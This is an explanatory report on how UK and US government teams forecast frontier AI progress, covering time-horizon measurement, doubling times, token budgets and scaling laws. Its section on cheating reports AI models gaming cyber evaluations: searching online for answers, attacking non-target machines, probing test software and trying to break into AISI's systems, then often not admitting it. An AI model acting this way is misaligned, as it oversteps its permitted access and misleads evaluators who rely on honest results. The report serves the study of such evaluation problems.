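# How government research teams forecast frontier AI progress and its national-security risks

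## What government AI forecasting teams are and what they predict

A government AI forecasting team is a group of state-employed researchers who judge how fast frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is improving, what dangers could follow, and what ministers should prepare for. These teams borrow methods from economic forecasting and intelligence analysis, and take much of their data from evaluations, which are controlled tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The best documented team is part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Forecasting is a smaller part of its work than testing, which makes up most of what it publishes.

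### From taskforce to institute

AISI originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives.

The government's first team for this work, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was making predictions before the institute existed. In its second progress report, it expected a few companies to finish training models in the first half of 2024 that "could produce another significant jump in capabilities" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). This is a forecast of sorts, with a date, which many official statements about AI lack. But it gives no probability and no measure of a significant jump, and because it says "could", almost any outcome would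 have been consistent with it.

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives his reasons: people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or chemical weapons, AI could damage public trust in information, and some experts feared that humanity would lose control of advanced systems. Ministers thought that developers were learning to build powerful systems faster than anyone was learning to make them safe, and that the first step was to understand the systems. Six months later, the institute had just over 30 staff in London and had published its first test results, on five models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

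In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, wrote to Parliament that year that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, although the new name suggests a narrower interest in criminals and hostile states. The institute's later *Our Research Agenda* reflects this broader view, listing "autonomous systems" as a priority alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, the manipulation of people and the resilience of society.

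### What the Strategic Awareness team does

The fullest public account of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) forecasting team is a job advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. The team's mission is to use technical insight into where AI is heading to prepare government for "the greatest challenges of transformative AI", meaning AI with very large effects on society. Its researchers carry out deep dives (quick, concentrated studies of one uncertain question), track indicators and warning signals, and write briefs for the officials and ministers who make decisions. The team also helps with "preparedness and policy development".

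The advertisement also shows what the team tries to predict. Recruits might lead work on capability trends, the labour market or loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. AISI also wanted knowledge of scaling laws (fitted equations relating a model's error to its size, training data or computing power), the chips and data centres behind the models, how fast businesses adopt AI, geopolitics, and AI outside the West. The methods include literature reviews, expert interviews, surveys, quantitative models and "national security indicators". AISI asked for people who like "scrappy and highly iterative work", which suits research that has to fit ministers' schedules.

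The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore know the institute mainly through its test results, and its views about the future mainly through what ministers choose to quote.

### Where the role ends

Four other kinds of organisation do related work. Model testers find out what a particular system can do now. Regulators can order a company to change or withdraw a product. Intelligence agencies collect information that others want to keep secret. Private forecasters may ask the same questions as a government team, often in public, but they do not advise a minister and have no access to classified material.

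In practice AISI overlaps with all of them except the regulator. It has no regulatory power, as The New York Times noted, and it gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to make AISI an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

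The overlap with testing is the most useful because Strategic Awareness can ask colleagues in the same institute for results that a private forecaster would have to wait for. Testers also use forecasting methods. AISI uses a technique from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, to measure how fast cyber skills are growing.

AISI has closer ties to the intelligence community than the word "research" implies. Candidates for Strategic Awareness need security clearance and must accept deeper vetting if asked. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. AISI develops its cyber risk scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence. Because of these ties, outside critics may never see some of the evidence behind AISI's judgements, though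 the ties do not make AISI an intelligence-gathering body.

Combining the roles of forecaster and policy adviser is harder to defend. Jade Leung is both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In February 2025 DSIT told Parliament that the institute also hosted the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI risks that the UK commissioned after the Bletchley summit and that was meant to be independent. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that AISI would publish proposals for international AI standards, on the same day that the government released AISI's warning about the risks. There are good reasons for such arrangements, chiefly that few people in government understand the subject. But the same people end up judging the danger, advising on the response and drafting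 the remedy, and if they misjudge the danger, no one is clearly placed to catch the mistake.

### Counterparts in other governments

The American counterpart has had three names in three years. It started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards body. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to American competitiveness and foreign threats, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump's order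 applies the new term to the same systems that federal law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, so the new name does not mean that the centre studies a new technology. Researchers reserve the term for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre a remit that covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and checks on foreign systems for backdoors. In the summer of 2026, the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISSI tests AI systems, but forecasting is not in its remit. Its closest duty is to assess the state of international competition in AI. NIST also wants the evaluations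 to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and it is hard to demonstrate a danger that is still two years away.

The centre is also small and unsettled. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. That is roughly right, since AISI's £66 million comes to about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026. The centre's director lasted a few days in April 2026, his successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a similar account, in which three senior officials were due to move there.

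The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although NIST has announced guidance from the centre on how to prepare for incidents during AI training and evaluation. That guidance covers good practice, whereas Congress had asked in August about the missing test results.

The US government has given its forward-looking AI work to other bodies. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a federal response. The President has also asked his scientific advisory council for a report on risks. Neither body is a standing team that could keep a record of its forecasts and learn from its errors.

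According to The New York Times, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to AISI. Unlike AISI, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A scientific panel of independent experts supports the office and can alert it to systemic risks. These alerts warn about a model or danger the experts have identified, and they need not include a forecast.

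Two other bodies write about the future, though testing models is not their main work. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers across all the sciences, described five scenarios for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). RAND, an American non-profit research organisation that receives much of its money from the US government, publishes policy analysis and has run a forecasting platform where participants assign probabilities to questions about world events. These two bodies offer more scenarios and explicit probabilities than AISI or CAISI, which have the most recent measurements of the models.

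### Five readings of one data series

Much confusion about official statements on AI arises because people use the words trend, projection, forecast, scenario and indicator loosely. An invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose an institute tests the best available model on the same set of software tasks every six months and records its time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon is 10 minutes in January 2024, then 20, 40 and 80 minutes at the next three tests, and 160 minutes in January 2026. The analysts could write any of the following.

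| Reading | What the analysts write | What would make it a bad statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | From January 2024 to January 2026 the time horizon doubled every six months. | Faulty measurements, or a curve that fits them badly |
| Projection | If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 640 minutes in January 2027. | Faulty arithmetic, or an assumption nobody should take seriously |
| Forecast | There is a 70% chance that a model reaches 480 minutes by the end of January 2027. | A poor record over many such forecasts |
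| Scenario | In early 2027 models do a full day's work unaided, thieves copy one of them, and ministers have a week to respond. | Incoherence, or uselessness for planning |
| Indicator | A result above 300 minutes in July 2026 would favour continued doubling over a slowdown. | A sign that is just as common in either future |

The trend follows the equation h = 10 × 2^(t/6), where h is the horizon in minutes and t is the number of months since January 2024. Setting t = 36 gives a projection of 640 minutes for January 2027. The calculation is not evidence that the trend will continue until then. A more cautious analyst might assume that the doubling time lengthens to twelve months from January 2026, which gives 320 minutes. Each projection correctly states what the horizon would be if its assumption about the doubling time held.

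A forecaster has to decide how likely the "if" is to hold. In the example, she has picked a threshold below the main projection but gives only a 70% chance of reaching it, because chips may run short or the tests may become too easy to measure progress. If the best model manages only 400 minutes in January 2027, that doesn't refute her forecast, since she allowed a 30% chance of missing the threshold. But about seventy of every hundred forecasts she makes at 70% should come true, and if only forty do, ministers should stop listening to her.

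The indicator comes from comparing the two projections at an earlier date. In July 2026 the fast path gives 320 minutes and the slow path about 226, so a threshold of 300 minutes lies between them. Forecasters need to choose the threshold beforehand for it to be useful, because once they know the result, almost any number can seem to confirm what they already believed.

### "Not a prediction about the future"

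In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first survey of two years of model testing, and warned readers not to take it as a forecast. In the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials also called the report "not a prediction about the future". But the headline findings in the same release included a trend, that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

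By the definitions above, the officials were right. A doubling time describes the slope of a line through past results, and reporting it doesn't require an opinion on where the line goes next. AISI was also entitled to protect its measurements, because critics could have used a wrong projection published alongside them to discredit the tests.

A forecast that extended the eight-month doubling time would also have been too low. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, tasks become about 2.8 times as long with an eight-month doubling time and 5.3 times as long with a five-month one.

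The disclaimer looks weaker alongside other statements by AISI and the government. In the introduction to the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute called it "plausible" that the trend may lead in the coming years to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. That statement is hedged and gives no number, but it is about the future. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), officials also promised to use the findings to inform policy and to keep the UK ahead of fast-changing risks, which they can't do using past data alone. A minister who funds cyber defences in 2027 based on the report must extrapolate the trend, and the disclaimer leaves the minister to choose the assumptions alone. Given how quickly the eight-month figure went out of date, a range of projections with stated assumptions would probably have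 been more useful than none.

Eleven months later, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that "on the current course" AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. ITPro gave AISI's doubling times as part of the research behind the Prime Minister's warning. Within a year, a trend that was officially not a prediction had therefore been used as evidence for one. That is legitimate, since evidence about the future has to come from the past. But the warning also assumes that the growth will continue and that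 methods of control will not keep up, and a sceptic would want to dispute those assumptions.

The sentence combines a projection with a forecast. "On the current course" sets a condition, as a projection does, "we believe" expresses the commitment of a forecast, and "could" weakens that commitment. The Frontier AI Taskforce's earlier prediction, from October 2023, also opened with "on the current course", but it was easier to check because it included a date.

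The letter also gives ministers a reason to use forecasts rather than wait for an indicator. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human involvement. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, the directors warned that signs of this process may appear only after it has begun. If so, a government that waited for those signs would lose the chance to prepare beforehand.

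## Measuring how fast AI capabilities grow

The doubling times in AISI's reports, eight months and then less than five, come from a method that METR introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Ordinary test scores are poorly suited to tracking a trend because they stop at 100%, and a minister can't tell from a score of 70% what work a model could take over. METR therefore measured the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take humans, a scale that has no upper limit and needs little explanation.

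### From a stopwatch to a doubling time

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the models will get. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark the results. The original set had 170 tasks, which take people between two seconds and eight hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). One of the longest, described in emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program using a graphics chip.

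METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, excluding failed attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

Next METR runs each model in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. METR launches six runs per task, about a thousand in all, and stops any run that exceeds a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

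The researchers now have a human time and a success rate for each task. Through these points they fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half, so H is the 50% horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a guide to the data by the research group Epoch AI, describes the same curve as a regression on the logarithm of human time.

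Setting P to 0.8 in the same equation gives the 80% horizon: (t/H)^b = 0.25, so t = H × 0.25^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A forum user, tdo (2025), reported in *tdko's Shortform* when OpenAI's GPT-5 was released that METR's figures for the model were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 5.5 implies that b is about 0.81. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and one broken task could spoil the result.

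A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time they take people. Tasks of the same length can differ in how hard they are for a model, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models also usually finish several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

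The last step turns horizons into a trend. The researchers take the models that were the most capable at their release, plot the logarithm of each horizon against the release date, and fit a straight line:

log₂ H = a + m/D

Here m is the release date in months and D is the doubling time. If the line rises by one-eighth of a unit a month, the horizon doubles every eight months. If b is about the same for every model, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each model, and both double at the same rate. METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

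METR chose an exponential curve after comparing it with linear and hyperbolic curves on data for AI models from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better. METR rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because the data showed no sign of slowing, and without any slowing the ceiling can't be estimated reliably. These results support using an exponential to describe past growth, but early growth towards a ceiling also looks exponential, so a good fit can't rule out a later slowdown.

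### AISI's cyber series

The AI Security Institute (AISI) initially measured models' cyber skills by how much experience a person would need to do the same tasks. On apprentice-level tasks, meant for people with less than a year in the field, the best models succeeded just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time by late 2025, according to AISI's Trends Report. In 2025, AISI tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. Analysts can't extrapolate the apprentice-level trend far, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

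The time horizon doesn't have this problem. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber task that models could complete half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The eight-month doubling time came from this series. The Trends Report calls it "an estimated upper bound" in the body but omits this qualification from the summary. The researchers therefore already thought that the true doubling time might be shorter than the figure that ministers and journalists repeated.

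AISI published the revision in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It set the success rate at 80% and allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

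In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed well above both the old trend line and the new one. AISI said it couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

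Part of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 probably comes from the different periods the estimates cover. The series in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, while the later trend line starts in late 2024 and leaves out the slower years. Progress could have sped up in late 2024 without speeding up again between the two publications. Officials who read the estimates as "eight months last year, under five this year" would infer an acceleration over the winter that the data don't establish.

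The estimates have very different implications for planning. If a model's horizon is one hour today and doubles every 8 months, it will reach 8 hours, a day's work, in two years. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it will reach about 34 hours, most of a working week. Even the small spread that AISI found by leaving out single models matters, because a doubling time of 5.0 months gives 28 hours after two years and 4.1 months gives 58. A 40-hour horizon would take about three and a half years to reach with an 8-month doubling time and just over two years with a 4.7-month one.

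By late November 2026, AISI had published no newer doubling time for cyber tasks on its blog. The figures ITPro connected with Burnham's warning on 30 November were therefore nine months old, long enough for about two doublings at the rate they describe.

### METR's software series and its revisions

METR's series started earlier and covers a broader set of software tasks. In the first version of its paper, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. In the current version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

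METR has revised the measurements several times since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, removed or repaired confusing tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. In March it corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that stops the fitted curve from following noise. After these changes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

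METR's estimated doubling time, like AISI's, depends on the period measured. Poleg, who charts METR's results file, reports about 188 days for the whole series and about 129 days since 2023. A commentary on the January revision, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. AISI fitted its own line to METR's 80% horizons from late 2024 onward and got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

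| Source of the estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% | From early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | Software | 50% | From 2019 | About 7 months |
| Poleg, from METR's file | Software | 50% | From 2023 | About 4.2 months |
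| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |

AISI and METR use different tasks, yet both estimate a recent doubling time of four to five months. This agreement is the best evidence for the trend, but it is weaker than agreement between independent methods would be. AISI took its technique from METR, both rely on estimates of how long tasks take humans, and they test many of the same models, so a flaw in the method would affect both sets of results.

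Errors in the human task times are one possible flaw in METR's trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published under a pseudonym in November 2026, recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in those times included. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Because the trend line is fitted to the logarithm of the horizons, an error that changes every human time by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

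The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model that can do a 3-minute task can therefore nearly do a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, is much harder. Models that crossed the 2-to-30-minute range doubled their time horizon several times with little extra skill, so an analyst who treats every doubling as an equal step would misjudge when progress was fast. This result applies to METR's tasks, and AISI would need to run the same check on its own tasks.

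In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. If he is right, "capability is growing exponentially" has no clear meaning. His objection doesn't apply to the narrower claim that the length of tasks models complete is growing exponentially. AISI needs only that narrower claim to forecast which cyber tasks models may soon complete, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent the models have become.

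### When the tests become too easy

Estimating a time horizon with a logistic curve requires some tasks that the model fails. If the model completes every task, the curve never falls to 80% within the data, and any sufficiently long horizon fits the results equally well. AISI reached this point in spring 2026, when success rates without a token limit were too high for it to calculate a horizon. The longest task in its cyber set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth whenever AISI removed the token limit.

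The evidence at the top of the range comes from only six long tasks, and AISI has only a few human timings for them, since each timing takes up to a day and a half of an expert's work. So the evidence is weakest for the strongest models, whose horizons matter most to ministers. The claim that two models beat the trend is much better supported than any figure for how far they beat it.

METR had the same problem with a larger set of tasks. It more than doubled its stock of long tasks, but weeks later its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a horizon of 16 hours doubles every four months, it reaches 64 hours after eight months, so test designers have to build much longer tasks to keep measuring.

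METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the extended chart relies more on judgement and less on measured times.

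### How much computing power the model may use

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable across models. The limit had seemed harmless because many older models plateaued early, when they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake. AISI explained earlier in 2026 that giving those models a larger token budget mostly added cost.

Newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) varied the token budget and measured models' success at each level. Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The paper also compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a person takes, using 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a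 one-hour task and billions for a week's work.

A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the tasks that determine a strong model's horizon. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. A minister who saw only the lower figure would have an estimate more than a year out of date. But if the longest task still took 12 hours, as in May, the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the tasks AISI tested.

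A larger token budget raises the measured growth rate as well as measured capability, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the lower budget was 4.7 months during that year, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. This is a rough estimate, because AISI didn't publish the 2.9-month figure and the 4.7-month figure covers a slightly different period. The effect is as serious as any of the statistical objections to the method, because AISI chose the budget for convenience and that choice changes the answer to its main question.

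*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) sensibly recommends publishing results at several token budgets side by side, stating the limits, and keeping them equal when comparing generations of models. AISI now tests at several budgets. A fixed low budget is adequate for comparing models over time, but a higher one is more relevant for judging what a hostile state could do, because such a state can pay for the tokens. Falling prices will later let criminals afford the same budget.

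Extra computing power doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

Researchers have also measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives OpenAI's model a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, close to AISI's estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their forecast turned out to be years too slow within a few months, even though the trend behind it fit past data well.

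### Models that cheat

Measuring the horizon also means assuming that a model that passes a task has done it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by AISI in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope or against its rules that gives the model a shortcut. In the cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Some models searched the internet for the answer, attacked computers that weren't the target, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the solution.

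All five models AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI had mistakenly made one test impossible to solve. In that test, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. More capable models didn't cheat more often than weaker ones, which suggests that developers' training methods affect cheating more than capability does.

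Undetected cheating would inflate the measured time horizon, especially at the upper end, where one false success among six long tasks can change the estimate a lot. It could also distort the trend if newer models' shortcuts are harder to detect. AISI uses a second AI model to flag suspicious runs and has people review the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes. It knows of no successful cheat that has affected those results. Asking the models whether they cheated is little help, because they often failed to admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

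The American centre, then still called CAISI, also found cheating in its tests and built a tool to search its old transcripts for more. Such checks take time and don't always make the result usable. Cheating significantly disrupted METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators have no neutral way to score the affected runs, because counting them as successes overstates what the model can do, while counting them as failures ignores that it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

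Cheating seems to distort the published cyber trend less than the token limit does. AISI checks for cheating by hand, and a few missed cases would have a far smaller effect than the limit, which has a known effect of a factor of seven. Cheating could become a bigger problem as models get better at concealing it, because reviewers can only remove the cheating they recognise.

### From the test to the workplace

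METR's tasks have clear instructions, require no cooperation with other people, and are scored automatically. The people whose times determine each task's length start with no background on it, much like a new contractor. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so a "two-hour task" may take that employee less than two hours. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* notes that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems.

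OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides direct workplace evidence by estimating how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

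These rates are far below what the tests imply. A model with a 16-hour horizon, whose success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, should complete a three-hour task about 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from OpenAI and Google data that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's workplace horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

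The logistic formula allows a rough check of Naam's argument. If the two groups of tasks stand for lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's figures imply that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, close to the rate in the test series, though from a much lower level. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, so the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The evidence is thin, with only two data points for each month, and the 80% values lie well outside the range that OpenAI reported. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them more. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam is right about the level and about reliability, but that he goes too far if he takes the slow growth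 at 80% as a sign that the whole trend is an artefact of testing.

METR's November update points to one cause of the gap. It included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

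This matters less for cyberattacks than for research. An attacker usually learns at once whether a break-in has worked, can try again after a failure, and doesn't need code that a maintainer would accept. AISI's cyber horizon may therefore be closer to real performance than METR's horizon is for research at OpenAI. The main exception is that nobody actively defends the systems in AISI's tests, and AISI says its results don't show how the same models would do against real systems with active defenders.

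## Scaling laws and computing power as a basis for forecasts

A time-horizon trend extends past progress without explaining it, so forecasters can't use it to tell a minister what would happen if chips ran short or a developer built a data centre ten times larger. For that, they need equations that relate a model's inputs to its performance, such as scaling laws. These relate a model's error to the number of its parameters (the values adjusted during training), the amount of text it learns from, and the computing power, or compute, used in training. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

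### Where scaling laws came from

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly as the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the compute grew. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Using ten times the compute, divided well between model size and training text, cut it by about 11%. Some of these relationships held as the inputs grew more than ten-million-fold.

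Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers accordingly built very large models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that, contrary to Kaplan and colleagues' results, model size and training text should each grow about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They tested this by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, a model four times its size, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training schedule for all their models,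 however long each one trained, and many of those models were very small. Their laws fitted the data closely but were a poor guide for developers for two years.

### Calculating a loss

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this equation to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B scale these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

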